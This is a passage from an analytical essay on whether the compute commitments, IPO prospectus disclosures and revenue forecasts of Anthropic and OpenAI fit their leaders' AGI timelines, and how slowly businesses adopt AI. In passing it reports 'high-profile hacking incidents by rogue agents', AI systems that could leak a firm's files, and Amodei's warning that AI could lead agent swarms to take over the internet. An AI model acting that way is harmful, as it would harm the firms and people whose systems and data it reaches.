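| Further Google-designed chips, for 2028 to 2031 | – | $125bn to $150bn | Not stated |

The September column totals $518 billion. The October column totals $637 billion without the last two rows and between $782 billion and $807 billion with them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautioned against treating the $807 billion as a fixed liability, because the figure includes possible spending as well as firm commitments.

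Anthropic's own $900.9 billion covers purchase commitments and leases running as far as 2045. Part of the increase may come from a new programme to lease capacity from companies that own and operate data centres. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises a report by Fortune, puts the programme's lease payments at $125.2 billion, though some of this could overlap with the Broadcom leases. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without a fixed price. That is close to the combined value of the AMD deal and the further Google-designed chips, so the $900.9 billion probably excludes both.

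Anthropic owes much less over the next few years than any of these totals. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and, according to Mint, about half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Together with the proceeds of its share sale, that would cover more than half of what it owes through 2030, before counting any revenue. Anthropic is therefore much less exposed than the company in Amodei's bankruptcy example.

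Anthropic is still exposed to a drop in demand, because most of its customers pay by use and can cut back, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. It warned in its prospectus that slower growth could increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Anthropic's suppliers would bear some of the loss if its growth fell short. Banks and an investment firm are financing a company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. This shared risk makes the orders slightly weaker evidence of Anthropic's own confidence, but it also means Broadcom is willing to risk money on Anthropic's growth.

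### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, then gave a figure of $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July figure is slightly more than the $840 billion in revenue OpenAI projected for the five years to 2030. Other expenses of $262 billion would bring the cash shortfall to $278 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

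This is an improvement on the $305 billion shortfall OpenAI forecast in May, but outsiders will still have to supply the money. CNA reported that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March was on track to run out by 2028. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If revenue over the five years came in 20% below plan and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would grow to about $446 billion. OpenAI's sales in late 2026 were already nearly 20% below plan.

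OpenAI expects to earn about 98 cents for each dollar it spends on compute, compared with $1.50 in Amodei's model. OpenAI's plan is closer to how Patel thought a company should behave if it expected AGI soon. But the plan comes from a presentation, which binds a company much less than a signed contract does. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in December put OpenAI's compute bill at around $750 billion through the end of the decade. OpenAI may have cut its plan, or the newspaper may have counted differently.

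### How compute limits revenue

Compute also limits how much revenue a lab can realistically project. CNA reported that Anthropic told investors future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If the company built powerful AI tomorrow, it could sell only as much as its chips could run. Most new capacity would take a year or more to arrive, though it can rent some at short notice, usually at a higher price.

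A rough calculation suggests that this limit is close to Anthropic's projection for 2028. After the $70.7 billion due by September 2027, Anthropic owes about $380 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. It took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and about $1.72 in the third. At those rates, spending $117 billion a year on compute would produce roughly $200 billion to $245 billion in annual revenue, compared with the $190 billion to $200 billion the company projects for 2028.

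The match is only approximate, because payments will vary from year to year and Anthropic signed some of the contracts after making the projection. But it suggests that the projection may depend more on how much compute Anthropic expected to have than on its view of AGI. To reach Goldman's forecast of $442 billion for 2029, Anthropic would need about twice as much compute as it has committed to buying, unless it earned more per dollar of compute. It would have to order the rest by about 2028.

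Revenue per dollar of compute could well rise. Anthropic's rose fivefold in little more than a year, from only 40 cents in early 2025. An hour of chip time running a genius-level AI should sell for more than an hour running a coding assistant, unless competition keeps the price down. A lab confident of having powerful AI in 2028 could therefore project far more revenue from the compute it had already ordered. Anthropic's projection implies about $1.67 of revenue per dollar of compute, slightly less than it earns now, so it doesn't seem to include such a jump.

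No lab can overcome the limited supply of compute just by spending more. Amodei told Patel that the world could not produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027. Financial Express reported that Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and that several competitors for compute have much more money.

### A bet on growth

Anthropic needs to grow to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered, but it would not need anything like AGI. If sales stayed at their October 2026 pace, it would take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030, while its compute payments through that year come to about $450 billion. At twice that pace, it would take in almost $690 billion, enough to cover those payments and leave about $240 billion for other costs.

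Anthropic's orders have also grown in line with its sales. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose nearly fivefold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026. Its annualised sales grew about fivefold over the same months. Before this increase, Amodei was already predicting powerful AI within a few years, so the orders probably grew because Anthropic was selling more and suppliers were willing to trust it with larger contracts.

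About half of Anthropic's payments for computing capacity fall after 2030, and it can soon cancel the SpaceX contract, which costs about $37 billion a year at full capacity. If it were betting on powerful AI arriving in 2028, it would have concentrated its spending around that year. These contracts would suit a company that gives powerful AI even odds of arriving by early 2029, as Amodei does, or one that expects it in ten years, as Patel suspected, provided the latter thought today's kind of AI would keep selling well in the meantime.

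## Whether forecasts shown to investors are deliberately cautious

The labs' leaders may believe their timelines, and the forecasts may look modest because the companies prefer to promise investors less than they expect. Amodei, for example, could sincerely think powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving by early 2029 and still show investors a 2028 forecast that leaves out most of the revenue it would bring.

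Deliberate caution explains the gap only if the company privately expects more revenue, on average, than it shows investors, and if most of the difference is revenue it expects from powerful AI. A company that expected to sell more coding assistants than it let on would also be cautious, but for reasons unrelated to AGI.

### Reasons to forecast low

A company that misses a forecast gives investors a reason to doubt all its other figures, and it usually loses more by missing a forecast than it gains by beating one. Anthropic's revenue had just grown by nearly half in a quarter when it disappointed some investors in October 2026. Within a week of the company disclosing some financial details at an investor event, they had lowered their valuation of it from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering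 costs* (2026). The disclosure may not have caused the whole drop. thezvi put the fall on prediction markets at only about 4%, because traders already knew that Anthropic had been through a difficult period.

Anthropic's founders also have more to gain from the share price in a year than from the price on the first day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, which would have brought them about $1.9 billion. Their whole stake was worth nearly $150 billion. They must hold most of their remaining shares for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By then, Anthropic will have published several quarters of results for investors to compare with their expectations.

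Some caution in forecasts is an honest allowance for risk, such as the risk of losing a large customer. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

### What US law does to forecasts

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements. Investors generally can't win damages in a private lawsuit over a failed forecast if the company already filed public reports, labelled the forecast as a forecast, and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. But the protection, in Section 27A of the Securities Act of 1933, excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering" (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

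Under Section 11 of the same 1933 act, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue the company over a material misstatement in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A forecast isn't a misstatement merely because it turns out wrong, but the company might have to defend the reasoning behind it in court. Buyers who made money have no loss to sue over, so the company's legal risk comes almost entirely from forecasts that are too high.

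Companies therefore usually leave revenue forecasts out of an IPO prospectus. Analysts at the banks selling the shares build their own models and discuss them with investors, which may be why Goldman Sachs described its forecast for Anthropic orally. When a columnist asked Anthropic about its prospectus, the company declined to comment, citing the "quiet period" rules on what a company may say around a share sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

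Legal risk is a better explanation for giving no forecast than for giving a low one. Anthropic did give projections to private investors in 2025. The safe harbour didn't cover those either, because Anthropic was not yet filing public reports. But private investors suing under the main federal anti-fraud rule would have had to show that Anthropic misled them knowingly or recklessly, so an honest forecast that included AGI carried much less legal risk.

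### Growth and transformative AI in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its revenue growth rate could decline over time and fluctuate. Almost any company whose quarterly revenue had just risen 1,368% in a year would give the same warning, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects.

Anthropic was bolder about the technology, writing that an abundance of AI would "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with a greater impact than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. In thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. So Anthropic didn't hide its belief in transformative AI from investors. But Reuters' accounts of the filing mention no revenue forecast to go with that belief, and the quoted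 statement gives no date for the transformation.

Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as Meta's. The risks included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI without enough safeguards. thezvi thought Anthropic was still playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

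Legal incentives can explain why Anthropic gave long warnings but no AGI forecast. A warning helps protect the company if the danger it describes occurs, whereas a revenue forecast gives investors something to sue over if the company misses it. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted this combination whatever its managers believed, so the missing forecast is weak evidence about those beliefs.

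### Forecasts against results

The projections that reached the press give a better test, because time has now caught up with some of them.

| Forecast made | What it covered | Forecast | Result | Result ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic's 2025 revenue, base case | $2bn | $4.59bn | 2.3 |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic's 2025 revenue, optimistic case | $4bn | $4.59bn | 1.15 |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic's 2025 revenue, optimistic case | $4.7bn | $4.59bn | 0.98 |
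| Oct 2025 | Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2026 | $20bn to $26bn | $81bn by the end of October | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic's 2026 revenue, optimistic case | $15.2bn | On course for about $53bn | 3.5 |
| By Jun 2026 | Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter | $10.9bn | About $11.6bn | 1.06 |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI's 2026 revenue | About $30bn | On course for about $35bn | 1.2 |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2026 | $70bn | About $50bn at the end of November | 0.7 |

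Anthropic's annual forecasts were far too low. It had budgeted for revenue to grow at most fourfold in 2026, but revenue is on course to grow more than elevenfold. In December 2025, Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*, citing the Financial Times, described the $26 billion target as annual revenue rather than a run rate. Even on that more ambitious reading, the target was only half of Anthropic's likely revenue.

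Anthropic beat its best case two years running, which is hard to attribute to luck. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of beating an honest best case, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so twice in a row, assuming the two years are independent. They weren't fully independent, because the coding tools that sold well in 2025 kept selling in 2026. Still, Anthropic either showed investors numbers it thought were too low or badly underestimated how far its sales could exceed its plans.

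There is good evidence that much of the underestimation was error rather than deliberate caution. Exame's *CEO da Anthropic confirma receita anualizada de US$ 7 bilhões* (2025) reports that Amodei told a business software conference in October 2025 that Anthropic had grown tenfold a year for three years but would not keep doing so for long. He therefore predicted slower growth in public as well as to investors. Outsiders with no shares to sell also forecast too little revenue. Greenblatt expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach around $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that in August 2026.

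The size of the errors also suggests honest uncertainty. If Anthropic routinely hid half of its expected sales, it would beat its short-range forecasts by as much as its long-range ones. But it beat its second-quarter forecast by only 6%, and it narrowly missed the best-case forecast for 2025 that it made late that year. One exception is that Anthropic told investors its run rate would surpass $50 billion within two months, according to a Fortune (2026) report from the start of June 2026, and by mid-August press reports put it above $65 billion. "Surpass" sets a minimum, so the forecast could have been deliberately cautious or just literally true.

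The biggest problem with explaining these forecasts as deliberately cautious is that Anthropic beat them without powerful AI. If it did forecast low on purpose, most of the revenue it left out came from ordinary products, so its record doesn't show that it also left out a large sum for AGI.

If Anthropic's projection for 2028 is too low by a similar factor (2.3 to 3.5), revenue that year would be roughly $450 billion to $680 billion, based on the projection's $195 billion midpoint. That is far more than the "low hundreds of billions" Amodei described for the whole industry in his slow case. But to reach even $450 billion with the compute it has already ordered, Anthropic would have to earn more than twice as much per dollar of compute as it did in the third quarter of 2026.

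### Reasons to forecast high

Cautious forecasts can also reduce how much money a company raises. The $2 trillion value that investors were discussing for Anthropic was about ten times its projected revenue for 2028. At that ratio, lowering the projection by $10 billion would reduce the company's value by about $100 billion. If the share price had fallen in proportion, Anthropic's offering of about $81 billion would have raised roughly $4 billion less.

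OpenAI's behaviour in October 2026 fits poorly with a general habit of forecasting low. It was rushing to raise money from investors before Anthropic's shares began trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It told them that its new Astra model had accelerated growth, and gave them the year-end target of $70 billion that it now looks unlikely to reach. Its budget a year earlier had been mildly cautious, projecting that revenue would grow about 2.2-fold in 2026, compared with the roughly 2.7-fold growth it was heading for. OpenAI seems to have become less cautious when it needed to impress investors quickly.

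The banks have an interest in optimism too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic's underwriters stood to earn $550 million in fees. But they also want investors to make money on the shares and return for the next sale, which gives them some reason not to set the highest price they can.

A company can also suggest enormous upside to investors without forecasting any revenue. In August 2026, *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic would probably put its potential market above $30 trillion, counting human labour rather than spending on software. The 191 technology companies in a broad US share index had revenue of $2.4 trillion the year before. Anthropic later valued knowledge work at $40 trillion, about 17 times that revenue. It never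 said how much of the market it would win, so it gave no forecast that it could miss, and investors could form their own ideas of the revenue from AGI.

### Caution and slowing growth

Deliberate caution more easily explains a low forecast than a forecast of slowing growth. The invented figures below show a company that expects to triple its revenue every year and two ways it could make its forecast more cautious.

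| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Yearly growth multiples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company expects | $50bn | $150bn | $450bn | $1,350bn | 3, 3, 3 |
| Forecast with every figure halved | $25bn | $75bn | $225bn | $675bn | 3, 3, 3 |
| Forecast without powerful AI | $50bn | $110bn | $200bn | $300bn | 2.2, 1.8, 1.5 |

If a company halves every figure in its revenue forecast, the growth rate stays the same. To make steady growth look like slowing growth, it has to leave out a larger share of its expected revenue each year. Leaving out revenue from powerful AI would have this effect, because powerful AI is more likely to have arrived by the later years.

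The best argument for this explanation is that the last row resembles the labs' real projections. But the row would look the same for a company that expected no powerful AI. It also doesn't match Anthropic's record. Anthropic's best case for 2026 was less than a third of what it is likely to earn that year. If the company had left out only powerful AI, its 2026 forecast would have been correct, because powerful AI had not arrived.

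### What Amodei told different audiences

If Amodei were hiding his expectations from investors, he should sound different when he talks to other people, and to some extent he does. In a policy essay in June 2026, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trends behind recent progress continued for "only a year or two longer". In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. The same month, CNN asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" but declined to give a probability.

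Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told investors at an event at JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks selling the shares, that AI was on "an exponential of cognition" that would keep opening new markets. He predicted that fields such as scientific research would be much larger than coding, just as coding had been much larger than chatbots. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* reports no date for powerful AI from the talk, but it quotes Amodei saying that the company was "very paranoid" about safety.

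He also told the investors that "Anthropic tends to under promise and over deliver". This is the closest he has come to confirming that the company is deliberately cautious, but he was explaining why Anthropic doesn't announce in advance which problems it will solve, and he didn't mention revenue forecasts. The remark also helps sell the company to investors. Those who believe it will expect more than Anthropic forecasts, so the company can show them a low forecast and still have them expect high revenue.

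The messages to different audiences therefore differ mostly in emphasis and dates. On the day trading began, Amodei repeated that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade, and said the hardest safety work lay ahead, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. Investors can also read his essays. George Arison, who runs the dating app Grindr, suggested to the BBC that dramatic claims about AI might be a way to win investors' support, because only a company that promised to take over every industry could justify such valuations (MyJoyOnline, *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley*). He also said Anthropic's staff might simply believe what they say.

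### How the share sale ended

Prospective buyers kept lowering their valuations of Anthropic until shortly before the sale. They discussed up to $2 trillion in early October and $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company's briefing later that month. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, fell 6.4%, and buyers moved to discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The Paypers reported that some investors were considering only $1.1 trillion.

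Anthropic set its IPO price range at $70 to $78 a share on 10 November. Strong demand let it raise the number of shares on sale from 825 million to about 980 million and sell them at $83. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO on record, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.8 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue to employees and others.

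At the closing price, the shares sold in the offering were worth about $14 billion more than buyers had paid for them. Anthropic and its banks had either underestimated demand or chosen to leave buyers a profit. The price alone doesn't show which, or whether buyers were counting on AGI. The $1.8 trillion valuation is about nine times Anthropic's projected revenue for 2028, which could reflect a small chance of enormous sales or confidence that today's products will keep selling. The Tech Portal cited analysts' estimates ranging from Morningstar's fair value of $92 a share to Melius Research's two-year target of $155.

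Anthropic's next forecasts should be easier to interpret because it is now a public company. The safe harbour can cover the revenue forecasts the company gives with its quarterly results, so it will have less legal reason to leave powerful AI out of them.

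## Whether deployment takes years after the capability exists

If businesses took several years to put powerful AI to work, a lab that built it in 2027 could honestly forecast nothing unusual in its 2028 revenue.

### Amodei's two curves

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that AI models are improving fast, and that their spread through the economy is also fast but comes later because it depends on what the models can do. He expected AI to spread faster than any previous technology, "but not infinitely fast".

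His main example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. It is easy to set up, and a programmer at a large company could in principle start using it as soon as one at a start-up, but start-ups adopt such products many months before a large food seller does. The large firm's lawyers have to review the product, its security and compliance staff have to approve it, and somebody has to give everyone access. Its leaders have to decide that spending $50 million makes sense, explain this to managers two levels below them, and plan how 3,000 developers will start using the tool. Old software may need rewriting first, which the AI can also do, but only once somebody asks it to.

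Drugs take longer because, although a genius-level AI might invent a cure quickly, a company would still have to manufacture it and get it through regulators. Amodei recalled that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine. He didn't expect most uses of AI to be that difficult. Patel pointed out that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work, so better drugs would avoid much of the delay, and Amodei agreed that trials would speed up a lot. He would add another year or two for robotics.

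Amodei thought the trillions in revenue might follow powerful AI by one or two years, and he could "even stretch it to five years", although he was sceptical of that. He guessed that Anthropic's tenfold annual growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Instead, its run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of the year, so customers were adopting AI faster than he expected.

### "Diffusion is cope"

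Patel called diffusion "cope", slang for a comforting excuse, which he said people use when a model can't do something. Employers go to a lot of trouble to hire people, risk choosing badly, and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages because people are useful. An AI should be much easier to take on. It could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, its copies could share what they knew, and a firm that liked one copy could add identical ones. If firms still hire people instead, the obvious explanation is that AI can't yet do the job.

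He had spent years trying to build AI tools for his own business. He said the models might do "a seven-out-of-ten job" on a task such as finding the best clips in a transcript, but he still hired people because he couldn't help the models improve over time as he could an employee.

Amodei accepted that some deployment was waiting for better technology, particularly models that can operate a computer reliably. But he insisted that diffusion was a real obstacle too, and Claude Code is good evidence for this. A start-up and a large firm can buy the same tool on the same day, so if the large firm starts using it many months later, the tool's limits are probably not the main reason. They could be part of it, since a large firm's old code may be harder for an AI to work on. Still, Amodei needs a delay of years to explain the early projections, and this example only supports a delay of months.

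Patel's comparison with hiring also leaves out a risk. An AI that can read all of a firm's files in minutes could leak them just as quickly, and every copy of it has the same flaws. A firm has good reason to check such a system more carefully than a new employee, especially after the "string of high-profile hacking incidents by rogue agents" that Business Standard described in October 2026.

If Patel is right that firms are slow to adopt AI mostly because it isn't good enough, sales would rise sharply soon after it became good enough. A modest revenue forecast for the years after a lab's predicted AGI date would then suggest that the lab doubts the date.

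### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect diffusion to be far slower than either Patel or Amodei does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a new method is invented, developers have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had reorganised production around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought adoption would be slowest where mistakes can kill people.

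On this view, even Amodei's outer limit of five years would be remarkably quick. But the comparison with factories is imperfect, because factory owners had to rebuild their premises, while most customers for AI already have the computers and internet connections they need. New firms can also organise their work around AI from the start. The surveys and sales figures of 2026 give some support to both sides.

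### How many firms use AI

*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Willison (2026), describes a US Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. Every two weeks, the survey goes to 200,000 businesses, a sixth of the total panel, so each business answers once every twelve weeks.

The share of US businesses that had used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that average pace, about eight percentage points a year, half would be using AI by late 2029. But the pace has picked up. The share rose by 3.3 points in the six months to mid-May and by 4 points in the next four and a half months.

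Older figures from the survey aren't comparable with these. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau then broadened it to AI used in any business function. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* put the share under the new question at double the share under the old one. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order. This seems to have made little difference, since the share in the survey ending on 1 November was 25.0%.

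Businesses have adopted AI about as quickly as they planned to. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reported that over 20% of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and by late June 21.7% were doing so. Few firms that had no plans to use AI seem to have adopted it because of the improved models of those months.

AI use is more common at large firms. Willison's six-survey averages show that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October, up from around 30% in February. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

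Other surveys give much higher figures. More than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Paying for AI is a stricter test than using it, so this figure is probably higher because it covers a different set of firms. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business training programme, and 86% said they used AI. But only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These owners chose to take a business course run by a bank, so they are probably keener on new tools than most.

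In early October, 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses were using AI, slightly more than the average for all businesses, although Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected health care to lag. The survey can't show whether these businesses were using it on patients, because it counts a clinic that uses AI for billing the same as one that uses it for diagnosis.

### How much more the same customers spend

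AI revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. The share of US businesses that use AI grew by about a quarter between mid-November 2025 and late July 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 3.5 times between the start of 2026 and August. The two figures cover different customers, since the labs also sell abroad and to individuals, but the gap in growth is large enough to suggest that most of the new revenue came from customers already using AI.

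Anthropic's prospectus supports this with its net revenue retention, which is what customers from a year ago pay now divided by what they paid then. Customers who have left count as paying nothing, and new customers are excluded. Anthropic's figure was about 900%, so a group that spent $100 a year earlier was now spending roughly $900, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explained. Snowflake, a data company known for fast growth, reported about 150% when it went public.

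Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history* objected to how Anthropic defines the measure. It includes any customer that paid at least $1 in the same quarter a year earlier, but excludes subscribers to Pro and Max, Anthropic's plans for individuals. A company that spent $100 on a trial and $1 million a year later therefore adds $100 to the earlier quarter's total and $1 million to the later one. Excluding subscribers also hides how many cancel.

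Even so, the measure allows a rough estimate of where Anthropic's growth came from. The company took in about $1.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Subscriptions of all kinds made up about a sixth of revenue that year. If the excluded subscribers accounted for about that share of the quarter's revenue, the other customers paid about $1.1 billion. Nine times that is about $10 billion, or roughly three fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some of this growth came from new users, because a software company that builds Claude into its product counts as one customer however many people it sells to.

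The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, Financial Express reported. About 250 of them spent at least $10 million. Many of these large customers were probably small ones a year earlier. Sacra puts the whole group's spending at $26.1 billion over twelve months, or about $2.2 million each, which is 74% of Anthropic's revenue. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, are already in this group. Anthropic can therefore at most double its number of large customers in the Fortune 500, and will have to sell much more to each one to keep growing quickly.

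Anthropic went further in the prospectus, claiming that Claude had seen "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". Protos noted that Anthropic had left the supporting revenue figure blank. The claim may be true of spending, but according to the Census figures, three quarters of US businesses still don't use AI.

### Whether more code means more software

Spending on AI could also run ahead of its benefits. Patel asked Amodei why coding tools hadn't led to a "renaissance of software", with many new features and products that wouldn't otherwise exist. Patel cited a study from the year before in which experienced developers, working on software projects they already knew, felt more productive with AI but finished about 20% less.

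Amodei replied that the benefit inside Anthropic was unmistakable, because the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. But he guessed that coding models were speeding up the work by only 15% to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier, and this was his impression of his own company's product. The study Patel cited is not much better as a guide to 2026, because it tested tools that predate the improved coding agents of late 2025.

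Amodei invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process you don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product takes 100 days to release and 30 of those days are spent writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the total falls only to 76 days, because testing, approval and design take as long as before. More code then produces only slightly more finished software until the firm speeds up the other steps too.

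This slow improvement in output doesn't at first hold back the revenue of a lab that charges by use, because customers pay for every token the coding tool uses, whether or not they end up with a product. If better products don't follow, customers may later decide that they are spending too much. A forecaster who extrapolates from 2026 sales is assuming that most customers won't decide this.

### Better models and wider use

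You and Bye distinguish between revenue growth due to progress and growth due to diffusion. Progress gives customers something new to pay for, and can keep adding revenue as long as the models keep improving. Diffusion brings existing models to more customers and more tasks, and slows a lot after a few years, once most people who want the models have them. If models stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye expect revenue would still grow for a while as use of the existing models spread.

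Nobody has published an estimate of how much past revenue came from customers having time to adopt AI tools and how much came from the tools improving, and it would be hard to make one. When a bank tries a coding tool in January and buys it for every developer in June, it has had time to approve the tool, but the tool has also improved.

The distinction greatly affects what the projections imply about AGI. If the two labs' sales keep growing fast until August 2027, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry even without further progress. If the AI of 2027 spread quickly enough, the two labs might therefore meet their projections of about $1 trillion for 2030 without powerful AI.

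Slow adoption explains low revenue better than slowing revenue growth. In the invented figures below, each year's AI could earn three times as much as the previous year's if customers used it straight away.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Yearly growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy immediately | $50bn | $150bn | $450bn | $1,350bn | 3 |
| Customers are always a year late | $17bn | $50bn | $150bn | $450bn | 3 |
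| The delay grows by half a year each year | $50bn | $87bn | $150bn | $260bn | 1.7 |

A constant delay makes all the revenue arrive a year later but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Growth is lower only if the delay keeps getting longer, as in the last row. Growth in that row happens to be close to the average of about 1.8 in the labs' actual projections. The delay could well keep getting longer, because programmers were the first to buy AI in large amounts, and hospitals and government offices will probably take longer. But a lab that expected its AI to improve more slowly would project much the same figures.

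### Deliberate delay

Labs can also cause delays themselves. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged the industry to slow down. He argued that "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to make AI safer (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had already delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. OpenAI took a similar step in September when it paused training its most capable models.

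Further delays are likely if the labs take their own warnings seriously. The Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's use of AI in its own research could increase its models' capabilities faster than it can develop the corresponding safety measures.

Holding back a finished model delays revenue without changing when AGI arrives, whereas pausing training delays AGI itself and makes the lab leader's predicted date wrong. A lab could also sell a model it is holding back to a few customers it trusts, which would bring in some revenue before a wider release.

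Neither can explain why the projections made in 2025 were so low, unless Anthropic was already secretly planning to slow down. Even Anthropic's latest projection for 2028 reached the press a month before Amodei's essay. Goldman's forecast dates from November, so the bank could have taken a slowdown into account. If the industry did take an extra year or two, powerful AI would arrive in 2029 or 2030 instead of 2028 and would add little to revenue before 2031.

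### The delay each claim requires

To work out how long deployment would have to take, we need a level of revenue that would show AGI is in wide use. One candidate is $500 billion a year for each developer, which is $2 trillion split equally among four. On Goldman's figures, Anthropic's sales reach that rate around the end of 2029, and on New Street's, around the middle of 2030. If Anthropic's own figure for 2028 is right, its sales can't reach that rate before the end of that year, so the delay must last at least until then.

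| Claim | Powerful AI arrives | Minimum delay, from Anthropic's 2028 figure | Delay on Goldman's forecast | Delay on New Street's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's website, March 2025 | Start of 2027 | 2 years | 3 years | 3½ years |
| Middle of Amodei's "one to three years" | Early 2028 | 1 year | 2 years | 2½ years |
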